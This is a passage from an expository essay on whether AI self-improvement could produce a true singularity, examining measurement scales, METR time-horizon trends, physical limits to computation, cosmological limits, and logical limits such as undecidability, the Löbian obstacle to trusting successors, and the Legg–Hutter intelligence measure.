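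Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, meaning one that comes from how they describe something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that a different choice of coordinates removes it. The singularity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates.

Suppose that a measure *A* goes to infinity at time *T*, and that we replace it with a new measure *B* that rises whenever *A* does. The change removes the singularity if *B* has a finite maximum or approaches a finite limit. Otherwise, *B* grows past every bound as *A* does, and also has a singularity at *T*. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does.

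Chess ratings illustrate both cases. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each player a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths is the odds that the first beats the second. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points.

| Strength relative to opponent | Elo lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 91% |
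| 100 | 800 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 99.99% |
| without bound | without bound | approaches 100% |

If a program's strength had a singularity, its Elo rating would have one on the same date, but its win rate would only approach 100%. Test scores and pretraining loss are also bounded. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it cannot fall below zero.

Taking logarithms keeps a singularity but can make it harder to see. The number of doublings is the logarithm of the horizon, apart from a constant. On the AI 2027 curve, this number goes to infinity at 45 months, but one day earlier it is only about 69. Logarithms can also change whether growth counts as super-exponential. For example, the solution of d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A* is super-exponential, but its logarithm grows only exponentially.

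Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about exponential improvement need a scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of extra capability, as with degrees Celsius, and that no such scale exists for AI. Benchmarks may show which of two models is better without showing by how much. If people know only the order of the models, they can stretch or compress the scale as they like, so whether progress has a singularity depends on which scale they choose. People can agree on whether there is a singularity without a scale of equal units, as long as they agree on which measures are similar.

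Ord thinks the time horizon is probably the wrong measure for detecting an intelligence explosion. It resembles the mean time between failures, so it could become infinite on a fairly narrow range of tasks. An AI with an infinite time horizon might still lack creativity or be unable to keep learning from experience, and another AI might solve much harder problems with less computing power. A long horizon also doesn't shorten rounds of improvement, because it measures how long a task the AI can manage, not how fast it works. Conversely, a measure such as effective compute could go to infinity while performance stayed limited on tasks whose results are hard to grade.

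### Does an eventual infinity support faster growth now?

Kwa and colleagues infer that if AI ever matches experts on all tasks, the time horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially. Matching experts on all tasks would make the horizon infinite, and an exponential is finite at every date, so the horizon would have to leave the exponential curve at some point. The inference is sound, but it doesn't establish when this will happen.

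In the model with a floor *q*, suppose that *h* doubles every 4.5 months and *q* stays at zero for years. The horizon then grows exponentially. If *q* later climbs to 50%, the horizon goes to infinity, but a floor of 5% makes it only 11% longer than it would be with no floor. An observer could therefore see almost perfect exponential growth until late in the process. The forecasters acknowledge this possibility, but their best guess is that the acceleration will become noticeable earlier.

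They also say that their argument could work with a very long finite horizon, such as a million years, because exponential growth might take too long to reach it. But going from 16 hours to a million working years takes only about 27 doublings, or about ten years at 4.5 months each. The argument therefore depends on superintelligence arriving sooner than that, which is part of what the forecast is meant to establish.

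Growth in the measured range has sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Either a 10% reduction per doubling or a single switch to a faster exponential would produce a fall of roughly this size between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration in several measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but expects it to slow once companies can no longer increase spending on reinforcement learning so quickly.

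Errors in the human timings are unlikely to explain the speed-up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for these errors. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. If METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, the true doubling times could be different, but this possible bias remains untested.

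Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor may not be equally difficult at every length either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises by about the same amount with each doubling of the time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Several leading models of 2023 and 2024 had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, which may account for some of the apparent acceleration. This pattern doesn't match a rule in which every doubling is easier than the last.

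The argument from eventual infinite horizons therefore gives little support to the 10% rule for horizons between 15 minutes and 10 years, the range the forecast covers. The argument about planning skills is more relevant because it concerns how difficult particular doublings are. Lifland expects the effect to become substantial only when tasks take weeks or months, and says the rule is probably too aggressive at shorter horizons. But longer tasks may also require more judgment, an area where METR found models weaker, and this could make later doublings harder.

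METR's longer tasks could help settle whether later doublings of task length are easier. If Nguyen and Fithian's method showed that difficulty rises less from one-week to two-week tasks than from one-hour to two-hour tasks, that would be direct evidence that they are, whether or not any horizon ever becomes infinite.

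## What limits does physics set?

Under known physics, a computer with finite energy can perform only finitely many operations in a finite time. This rules out completing infinitely many rounds of improvement by any given date, but the limits are far above today's machines. At room temperature, chips could become roughly 100,000 times more energy-efficient before reaching the thermodynamic limit, and the power available to them could grow by a much larger factor.

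### Energy, speed, memory and distance

Erasing information costs energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat for each bit it erases, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, or about room temperature, this comes to:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

Lloyd (2000) explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the laws of motion never take two different states to the same later state. If a computer resets a bit that could have been 0 or 1, the old value must therefore leave a trace, either in another part of memory or in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

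Refrigeration does not get around this limit. Erasing a bit at 3 K takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 K, but even an ideal refrigerator needs 99 times that smaller amount to pump the heat out into surroundings at 300 K, so the total is the same.

Energy also limits speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy *E* (measured from its lowest possible energy) needs at least π*ħ*/(2*E*) seconds to reach a state fully distinguishable from its starting state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The fastest case is an equal combination of a state with energy 0 and a state with energy 2*E*. The two parts oscillate at different rates, and the system becomes fully distinguishable once they are half a cycle apart. Flipping a bit requires such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) operations a second,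 or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. Dividing the energy among many processors leaves the total unchanged, because each one runs more slowly.

The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most 2π*ER*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. For one joule in a sphere one metre in radius, this is about 2.9 × 10²⁶ bits. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived the bound by imagining an object falling into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from view, so the entropy of the black hole, which is proportional to its surface area, has to rise by at least as much.

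No signal travels faster than light, which takes 3.3 nanoseconds to cover a metre. If a round of AI improvement needs results from every part of a data centre one kilometre wide, it cannot take less than 3.3 microseconds. A smaller machine has a shorter delay, but it can store less information with the same energy.

If the energy of an AI system never exceeds *E* before a date *T*, the system can perform at most 2*ET*/π*ħ* operations by that date. Each round of improvement takes at least one operation, so the number of rounds is finite. A memory of *I* bits has at most 2^*I* distinguishable states, so a measure that gives every state a finite score has a highest score. However, a measure such as questions per error may give some states an infinite score.

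Jafari and colleagues use physical limits in a similar way. A cap on a data centre's power also caps the number of bits it can erase each second. If every unit of capability takes at least a fixed number of erasures, capability can grow at most linearly over time. But that premise depends on how capability is measured, and better algorithms may produce more capability per erasure.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

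Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. The computer contains 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy, by *E* = *mc*². If all of this energy went into computing, it could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

To estimate the memory of a one-kilogram computer, Lloyd imagined all its mass turned into light and counted the states the light could be in. The result was about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far below the roughly 10⁴² bits that the Bekenstein bound allows. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold just 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits.

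The machine would run at nearly 600 million kelvins, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. To avoid overheating, it would have to make fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even then, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. It would also have to do most of its work in parallel, because each bit could flip ten billion times in the time a signal took to cross the machine.

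Lloyd stresses that nobody may ever reach these limits. A less extreme design that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

### How many doublings remain?

A data centre drawing 946 megawatts at room temperature could erase at most this many bits a second:

9.46 × 10⁸ / (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁹

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses about 1,000 watts. If the data centre used all its power for these chips, with none for cooling or networking, it could run 946,000 of them and perform about 2.1 × 10²¹ operations a second.

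Comparing the two figures requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand logic gates. If each gate erases about one bit, the limit is 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations a second, roughly 155,000 times the current figure, or 17 doublings.

| Bits erased per operation | Limit on operations per second | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (only the result overwrites something) | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 23 |
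| 1,000 (about one per gate) | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 17 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 14 |

A chip twice as efficient as the B200 would have one doubling fewer left.

Ordinary silicon chips will probably stop improving before they reach Landauer's minimum, partly because heat can flip a bit by accident. If an energy *E* holds the bit in place, the probability of a flip is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). A chip with 10¹¹ transistors, each switching 10⁹ times a second, makes about 3 × 10²⁷ switches a year. To expect no more than one accidental flip in that time, its designers need *E* to be about 63*kT*, or 91 times Landauer's minimum. If the chip loses that energy at every switch, about 11 of the 17 doublings remain. Error correction could recover some of the lost doublings, but charging the wires between transistors uses more energy. Ord likewise warns that even the best possible silicon chip may be far below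 the physical limits.

Computation can also grow through the use of more power:

| Change | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reach Landauer's limit (1,000 erasures per operation) | 155,000 | 17 |
| Power rises from 946 megawatts to the world's electricity supply, about 3.5 terawatts | 3,700 | 12 |
| Power rises from there to the whole output of the Sun | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 47 |
| Power rises from there to that of 200 billion such stars, about the number in our galaxy | 2 × 10¹¹ | 38 |

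This makes more than 110 doublings in total, but they could not all happen quickly. Ord points out that growth beyond the solar system would be slow, because the volume a civilization can reach at a fixed speed grows only as the cube of time. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so the last 38 doublings would take tens of thousands of years even at the speed of light.

Manufacturing is a much nearer constraint. The world's electricity could run about 3.5 billion chips of 1,000 watts each, but making that many would take 350 years at ten million a year. Faster growth requires more factories and power stations, which take years to build unless AI can speed up construction as well as research. Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and it could end long before chips reach any of the limits he calculated.

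The tables count operations, not what software achieves with them. Better algorithms could raise capability without new hardware, though logic sets separate limits on what any program can compute. The tables also don't show how likely AI is to stop at any particular ceiling.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and computing does not always require erasure. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so information is lost. The Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It has three inputs and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which the gate leaves unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the original state.

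In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can perform any computation using only reversible steps. In principle, such a machine can recover the energy it uses for each operation. The limit of 17 doublings therefore applies to chips that erase bits, and reversible machines could exceed it. Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones.

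The limits on speed, memory and signal delay still apply to reversible computing. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that a computer can avoid wasting energy only if it runs arbitrarily slowly and stays in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature. Real machines also make errors, and erasing each erroneous bit dissipates at least *kT* ln 2 of energy.

An AI system that keeps learning must erase something to make room for new information once its memory is full. It could avoid erasure by taking in nothing new, but a finite memory has finitely many states, so an isolated deterministic computer would eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. It could then run forever, but it would have no new thoughts. Krauss and Starkman call this "eternal reshuffling of the same data" and do not count it as life.

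### How much can the universe compute?

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how many operations all the matter within our cosmic horizon could have performed since the Big Bang. He ignored small numerical factors and proceeded as follows:

1. If the universe has age *t* and density *ρ*, the region within the horizon has a volume of about *c*³*t*³ and contains energy of about *ρc*⁵*t*³.
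2. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, this energy allows about *ρc*⁵*t*⁴/*ħ* operations over the time *t*.
3. The density is about 1/(*Gt*²), where *G* is the gravitational constant. The total is therefore about (*t*/*t*ₚ)², where *t*ₚ is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds.

Lloyd calculated that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, on about 10⁹⁰ bits of memory (or 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can store information too). He also calculated that all the computers people had built by about 2001 had performed no more than about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

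His formula covers the past, and its total quadruples whenever the age of the universe doubles. If this continued forever, the total would be potentially infinite. But the formula assumes that matter dominates the universe, and the expansion of the universe is now accelerating.

Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated what acceleration implies if it comes from a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space. Distant galaxies then recede faster than light, and a civilization can no longer reach them. The limit follows in three steps:

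1. Suppose that machines spread out at almost the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home. They can use only an eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion also stretches the radiation, so only an eighth of that energy arrives on average. The total is 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.
2. The horizon gives off faint radiation at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and keeping a computer colder than this takes a constant supply of energy.
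3. Dividing the energy by *kT* ln 2 at that temperature gives at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, for all of the future.

Computing on the spot and sending home only the results would allow about a sixth as much. Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot last more than 600 years. Going from a single bit to 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ takes about 400 doublings, or 600 years at one every 18 months.

Reversible steps could allow more operations for the same energy, but memory would still be finite. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* (2004) reports an argument by the physicist Raphael Bousso that any one experiment in such a universe can access at most about 10¹²² bits. An ordinary computer could search only about 10⁶¹ of them, because most of a larger memory would pass beyond the horizon before the search finished.

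### Dyson's endless thought

In 1979, before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that thought could continue forever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that the universe would expand forever and that thought depends on a system's structure, not its material. A mind could then run more slowly at lower temperatures. Its rate of thought would be proportional to its temperature *T* and its power use to *T*², so each thought would use energy in proportion to *T*.

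Cooling alone is not enough, because a cold system has trouble getting rid of heat. The power it can radiate falls as *T*³, faster than the power it uses. Dyson's solution was hibernation. A society would spend less and less of its time awake, while continuing to radiate heat as it slept. In his example, both the temperature and the waking fraction fall as *t*^(−3/8). These rates have two consequences:

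- Total thought grows as *t*^(1/4), which has no upper bound. Each doubling of it takes 15 times as long as all the time before.
- The cost of the *n*th unit of thought falls as 1/*n*^1.5, and these costs have a finite total.

Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could continue forever on the energy the Sun radiates in eight hours. Its thoughts would be a potential infinity, because at any date it would have had only finitely many, with more still to come. It would divide its energy as Aristotle divided a line, into ever-smaller parts with no last one.

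Accelerating expansion rules out Dyson's assumption that the energy needed per thought can keep falling. With a cosmological constant, the temperature has a minimum, so each thought requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply allows only finitely many thoughts. *Scientific Eschatology* (2005) also concludes that Dyson's plan fails if the cosmological constant is a true constant of nature.

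Krauss and Starkman argue that Dyson's hibernation plan would fail even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy. Any clock made of finitely many particles will eventually break down, and no one would be awake to repair it. Dyson also wanted memory to grow without limit, for example by storing information in ever more precise angles between stars. Krauss and Starkman reply that a finite system cannot provide the infinitely many states that endless computation requires. They still think life could last more than 10⁵⁰ years.

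*The Beginning and the End* (2013) calls reversible computation highly promising for a civilization that wants to endure forever. But to compute reversibly, a civilization with finite memory would have to avoid erasing anything, including its mistakes.

### Tipler's infinite computation

The physicist Frank Tipler proposed a universe in which life carries out infinitely many computations in a finite time. In *Cosmological limits on computation*, Tipler (1986) asked under what conditions a true universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, could exist. He concluded that the universe would have to be closed (here, finite in size) and collapse to a single final point, which he later named the Omega Point. In such a collapse, no region permanently loses contact with the others.

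A collapsing universe heats up, which would allow thought to speed up. Dyson considered this case and found that thought would not speed up enough for an infinite amount of it to take place. If life stayed close to the temperature of its surroundings, the rate of thought near the end would rise as 1/√*τ*, where *τ* is the time left. The rate goes to infinity, but the total amount of thought in the remaining time is proportional to √*τ*, which is finite.

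Tipler therefore needs a collapse in which all regions of the universe stay in contact. *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography* (Tipler, 2001) argues that life would steer the universe towards the Omega Point, and that it could do so because the collapse is chaotic and small interventions can have large effects. Keeping all regions in contact would take infinitely many actions, so life would have to process an infinite amount of information before the end. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler, 2007) suggests measuring time near the end by the number of experiences instead of seconds.

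Completing infinitely many computations before the universe finished collapsing would be a supertask. The Margolus–Levitin bound does not rule it out, because the energy available to life would grow without limit. The infinite series would be complete by the end of the collapse, though it would have no last step. But the Omega Point is a boundary of time, not a moment within it, so a computer would not contain the infinite result at any moment, just as the curve 1/(1 − *t*) has no value at *t* = 1.

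Accelerating expansion is a more direct objection to Tipler than to Dyson, because a universe that expands forever never collapses. Tipler replies that the acceleration must end. He argues that quantum mechanics does not allow information to disappear, and that black holes would destroy information if they had time to evaporate completely, so the universe has to collapse first. *Genesis*, another of Tipler's papers, proposes that life would end the acceleration sooner by annihilating protons. His argument for collapse depends on the disputed premise that evaporation destroys information. Lloyd mentions work in string theory suggesting that the radiation from a black hole carries the information out, in which case the universe would not have to collapse.

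Recent observations have made a collapse somewhat more plausible. Some measurements suggest that dark energy, the name for whatever is accelerating the universe's expansion, is weakening. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) fits a model with a negative cosmological constant, in which the universe ends in a big crunch. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) combines a survey of galaxies with data on exploding stars and radiation from the early universe. Under one model of dark energy, it assigns 93.8% of the probability to cases that end in collapse. However, the best-fitting case does not end in collapse, and the percentage depends on assumptions made before looking at the data.

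The evidence on dark energy is unsettled. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported in June that the universe's expansion is still accelerating. In November, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported that the final results of a major galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) called a big crunch a "remote possibility".

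If dark energy fades, Krauss and Starkman's limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits no longer holds as stated, because it assumes dark energy is constant. But a collapse alone would not allow the infinite computation Tipler describes. Tipler's argument requires a closed universe, while Gialamas assumes a spatially flat one. Tipler also considers a collapse to a single point infinitely improbable unless life steers it. Without that steering, Dyson's calculation still gives only a finite amount of thought.

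## What limits do logic and computation set?

No program can solve every mathematical problem, and some solvable problems provably need more steps than any computer could perform. A system that relies on strict proof also cannot fully verify a successor that reasons the same way. These limits allow endless improvement, but they rule out a final stage at which an AI could solve every problem.

### Problems that no program can solve

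In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program *H* could. A programmer could then write a program *D* that reads the text of any program and uses *H* to check whether that program stops when given its own text. *D* then runs forever if *H* outputs "stops", and stops if *H* outputs "runs forever". When *D* is given its own text, either output from *H* is wrong, so *H* cannot exist.

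For any finite list of programs, however, some program gives all the right answers, because it can store them. No single program does this for every list, so the order of "every" and "there is" matters here as it does for capability.

Kurt Gödel had found a similar limit on proof in 1931. In any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof. One of them is the statement that the theory is consistent. Adding that statement as a new axiom gives a stronger theory, which cannot prove its own consistency either. Every theorem prover built on a sound theory of this kind therefore has a stronger successor, and these successors form a potential infinity, with no final stage at which a prover is complete.

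Completing the series by pooling the axioms from all the finite stages into one theory would not help, because a computer could still list those axioms, so Gödel's theorem would apply again. In standard set theory, the set of all true statements about whole numbers exists as an actual infinity, but no program can list its members.

These results don't place a ceiling near human ability. If a computer could in principle simulate human reasoning, the same limits apply to people.

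### Can a program recognise every improvement?

A self-improving system needs some way to decide which changes to accept. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic test can always finish, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 and stops, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0, and someone proposes a replacement that works as follows:

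1. It runs the test on itself.
2. If the test accepts it, it outputs 0.
3. If the test rejects it, it outputs 1.

The replacement is better than the current program exactly when the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the test does not help, because the same limit holds for tests that may err up to a third of the time.

A test can avoid false acceptances by requiring a proof that each change is an improvement. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which uses such a test. But Moser and colleagues show that any test of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements, because those improvements can't be proved in the test's proof system.

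Time limits make the problem solvable. If a program scores only when it finishes within a fixed number of steps, the test can run a finite list of candidates and pick one that scores higher. A replacement that tried to run this test on itself would run out of time. But the test now guarantees improvement only on the time-limited score, which can rise while real performance falls. In one example, the first program can solve all ten tasks, but too slowly to get credit for any. With each update, the program becomes fast enough at one task to get credit for it but loses the ability to solve another. After five updates, the number of tasks it solves within the limit has risen from zero to five, but the number it can solve at all has fallen from ten to five.

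Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose the loss. They also say that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement. But the example shows that a long record of accepted updates is weak evidence that each system was better than the one before.

### Proved and conjectured costs

Even when a program can solve a problem, it may need too many steps. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies that computers can solve some problems in about *n*³ steps but not in *n*², where *n* is the length of the input. The proof resembles Turing's. It uses a program that reads another program's text, runs that program on the same text for up to *n*² steps and gives the opposite answer. Any program that finishes within *n*² steps therefore gives a different answer from this one when it reads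 its own text, so it cannot solve the same problem. Even a very intelligent AI could not find a program that solves such a problem within *n*² steps, because none exists.

The theorem also sets limits on some familiar tasks, such as playing chess. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on boards of *n* by *n* squares, with no limit on the length of a game. Their result implies that the time needed to find the best move in every position grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. This bound applies to perfect play on boards of every size, so it does not rule out a program that beats every human on the ordinary board.

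Most of the limits that computer scientists rely on are conjectures. They have not proved that these problems are hard, only failed for a long time to find faster methods. Two well-known examples are:

- 3SUM: given *n* numbers, decide whether three of them add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps.
- All-pairs shortest paths (APSP): find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of *n* points. The textbook method takes about *n*³ steps.

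For decades, researchers could not lower either exponent, and they assumed nobody could when arguing that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the assumption for both problems with algorithms that take about *n*^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and *n*^2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, and the two researchers then simplified, strengthened and extended it. Claude also checked the main results with the proof assistant Lean. A follow-up, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), gives a simpler derivation.

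The new algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers but calculates only selected entries of the result. Researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and APSP into this problem, and had taken that as evidence that it was hard. Once someone found a fast method for it, the same conversions produced fast methods for 3SUM and APSP.

Researchers had also proved lower bounds for both problems, but only for restricted kinds of program. For example, a program that solves 3SUM only by comparing combinations of three numbers at a time needs about *n*² comparisons. The new algorithm works differently, so this bound does not apply to it.

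The speedup is tiny in practice. Ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM algorithm halves the number of steps only when *n* reaches about 10³⁷⁶. But the result shows that a conjectured limit can turn out to be false even after decades of failed attempts to beat it, so forecasters should not treat conjectured limits as firm ones.

Another conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, has not been disproved. It concerns logical formulas with *n* variables, each of which can be true or false. The task is to find values that make the whole formula true. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm can reduce the 2 to a smaller number for all such formulas. If it is correct, the roughly 110 further doublings of computing power available from better chips and all the starlight in our galaxy would allow only about 110 more variables in the hardest cases.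 With an algorithm that took 1.5ⁿ steps, the same doublings would allow about 188 more.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, argues that if conjectures of this kind hold, computers will only ever find approximate solutions to some problems. He concludes that better solutions will have to come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. This does not follow, because a more intelligent designer might find a better approximation method or notice that the cases people care about are easier than the worst ones.

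### Trusting a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied AI agents that take an action only after proving that it will achieve their goal. Such an agent runs into difficulty when it wants to rely on another agent's proofs. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives a simple case:

1. An agent may act once it has proved a statement *A*. It builds an assistant that uses the same system of axioms and rules, *S*.
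2. The assistant reports that it has proved *A*.
3. The agent now knows that *S* proves *A*. To conclude that *A* is true, it needs the principle "if *S* proves *A*, then *A*".
4. By Löb's theorem, a consistent *S* can prove this principle only for statements that it can already prove.

The agent therefore has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows that every line will be correct. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Gödel's result about consistency is the special case of Löb's theorem in which *A* is a false statement such as "0 = 1".

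The obstacle is more serious when an agent builds a successor that will act by itself. The agent must prove in advance that everything the successor proves will be true. It can do this if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ add the principle that everything *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same principle for *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₉₈. After 100 handovers, the current agent uses *T*₀, and the series has no weaker theory for its successor to use.

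Each theory in the series allows only a finite number of handovers, although for any number *n*, some theory in the series allows *n* of them. Researchers have therefore looked for designs in which the chain of successors never has to end.

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one such design, developed with Paul Christiano. The theories have this form:

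*Tₙ* = PA + (*ψ*(*n*) → Con(*Tₙ*₊₁))

PA is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and Con(*Tₙ*₊₁) means that the next theory is consistent. *ψ*(*n*) means that the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, a computer can confirm *ψ*(*n*) for any particular *n* by checking that number. So each theory proves that the next is consistent, and the sequence has no end. But PA cannot prove that this holds for every theory in the sequence.

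Proving that a successor's theory is consistent is enough only for goals of the form "never do X", where a finite check would reveal any violation. If the theory wrongly proved that X would never happen, it could also prove that X did happen, using a finite check of the moment when it happened, and so would be inconsistent. For other goals, a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

Another design, parametric polymorphism, uses an unspecified number *κ* in place of a definite level in the series. According to *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an agent of this type can always build a successor like itself. Weaver calls Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions clever but "nonstandard" in flavour, and thinks any solution will probably be nonstandard too.

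Weaver's own solution replaces truth with "assertibility", which means having a perfect justification. A theory can then prove that all its theorems are assertible without running into Löb's theorem, as long as it cannot infer in general that assertible statements are true. This lets an agent act on an assistant's proofs. For successors that act by themselves, Weaver adds a number that falls by one at each handover. A large enough starting number allows a finite chain of any length, but no ordinary whole number can fall by one forever and stay positive. An endless chain therefore needs a "nonstandard" starting number, which obeys the same axioms but is larger than every ordinary whole number.

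Later researchers changed other assumptions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two replacements that avoid the obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

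The obstacle posed by Löb's theorem matters less for systems that do not require proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI's recent successes have come from statistical learning, not logic. It adds that proofs about the world depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. AI companies also use tests to choose new models. The theorem therefore limits how certain a system can be about its successor, not how capable the successor can be. Certainty is still valuable because a more capable successor may pursue a different goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the harder problem of building a successor that is more intelligent but still trustworthy.

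### The procrastination paradox

Complete trust between agents can also lead to failure. Suppose that an endless chain of agents has to make sure that someone presses a button at some time, no matter when. Each agent may leave the task to its successor if it can prove that someone will eventually press the button. If the agents could fully trust one another's proofs, each could reason as follows:

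1. My successor will either press the button or prove that a later agent will.
2. Whatever my successor proves is true.
3. So someone will press the button even if I do not.

Every agent then leaves the task to the next, so no agent ever presses the button. This cannot happen in a finite chain, because the last agent has no successor to rely on.

Yampolskiy lists the paradox among the obstacles to self-improvement. He argues that a system may put off a change forever if making it later is just as desirable as making it now. But something is usually lost by waiting. If the value of pressing the button halves each day, an agent does better by pressing it now than by leaving it to anyone else. A deadline also removes the problem.

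The paradox arises with goals of the form "eventually do X", because the agents can delay X for any finite time without having failed. Fallenstein's design avoids the paradox by allowing only goals of the form "never do X", where any failure happens at a definite time.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

The limits so far concern particular tasks. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of general ability in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

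Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent, which may be a person or a machine.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game, that sends the agent observations and rewards. The sum includes every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
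- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

Simpler environments get more weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one billionth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it did well in only one fairly complex environment.

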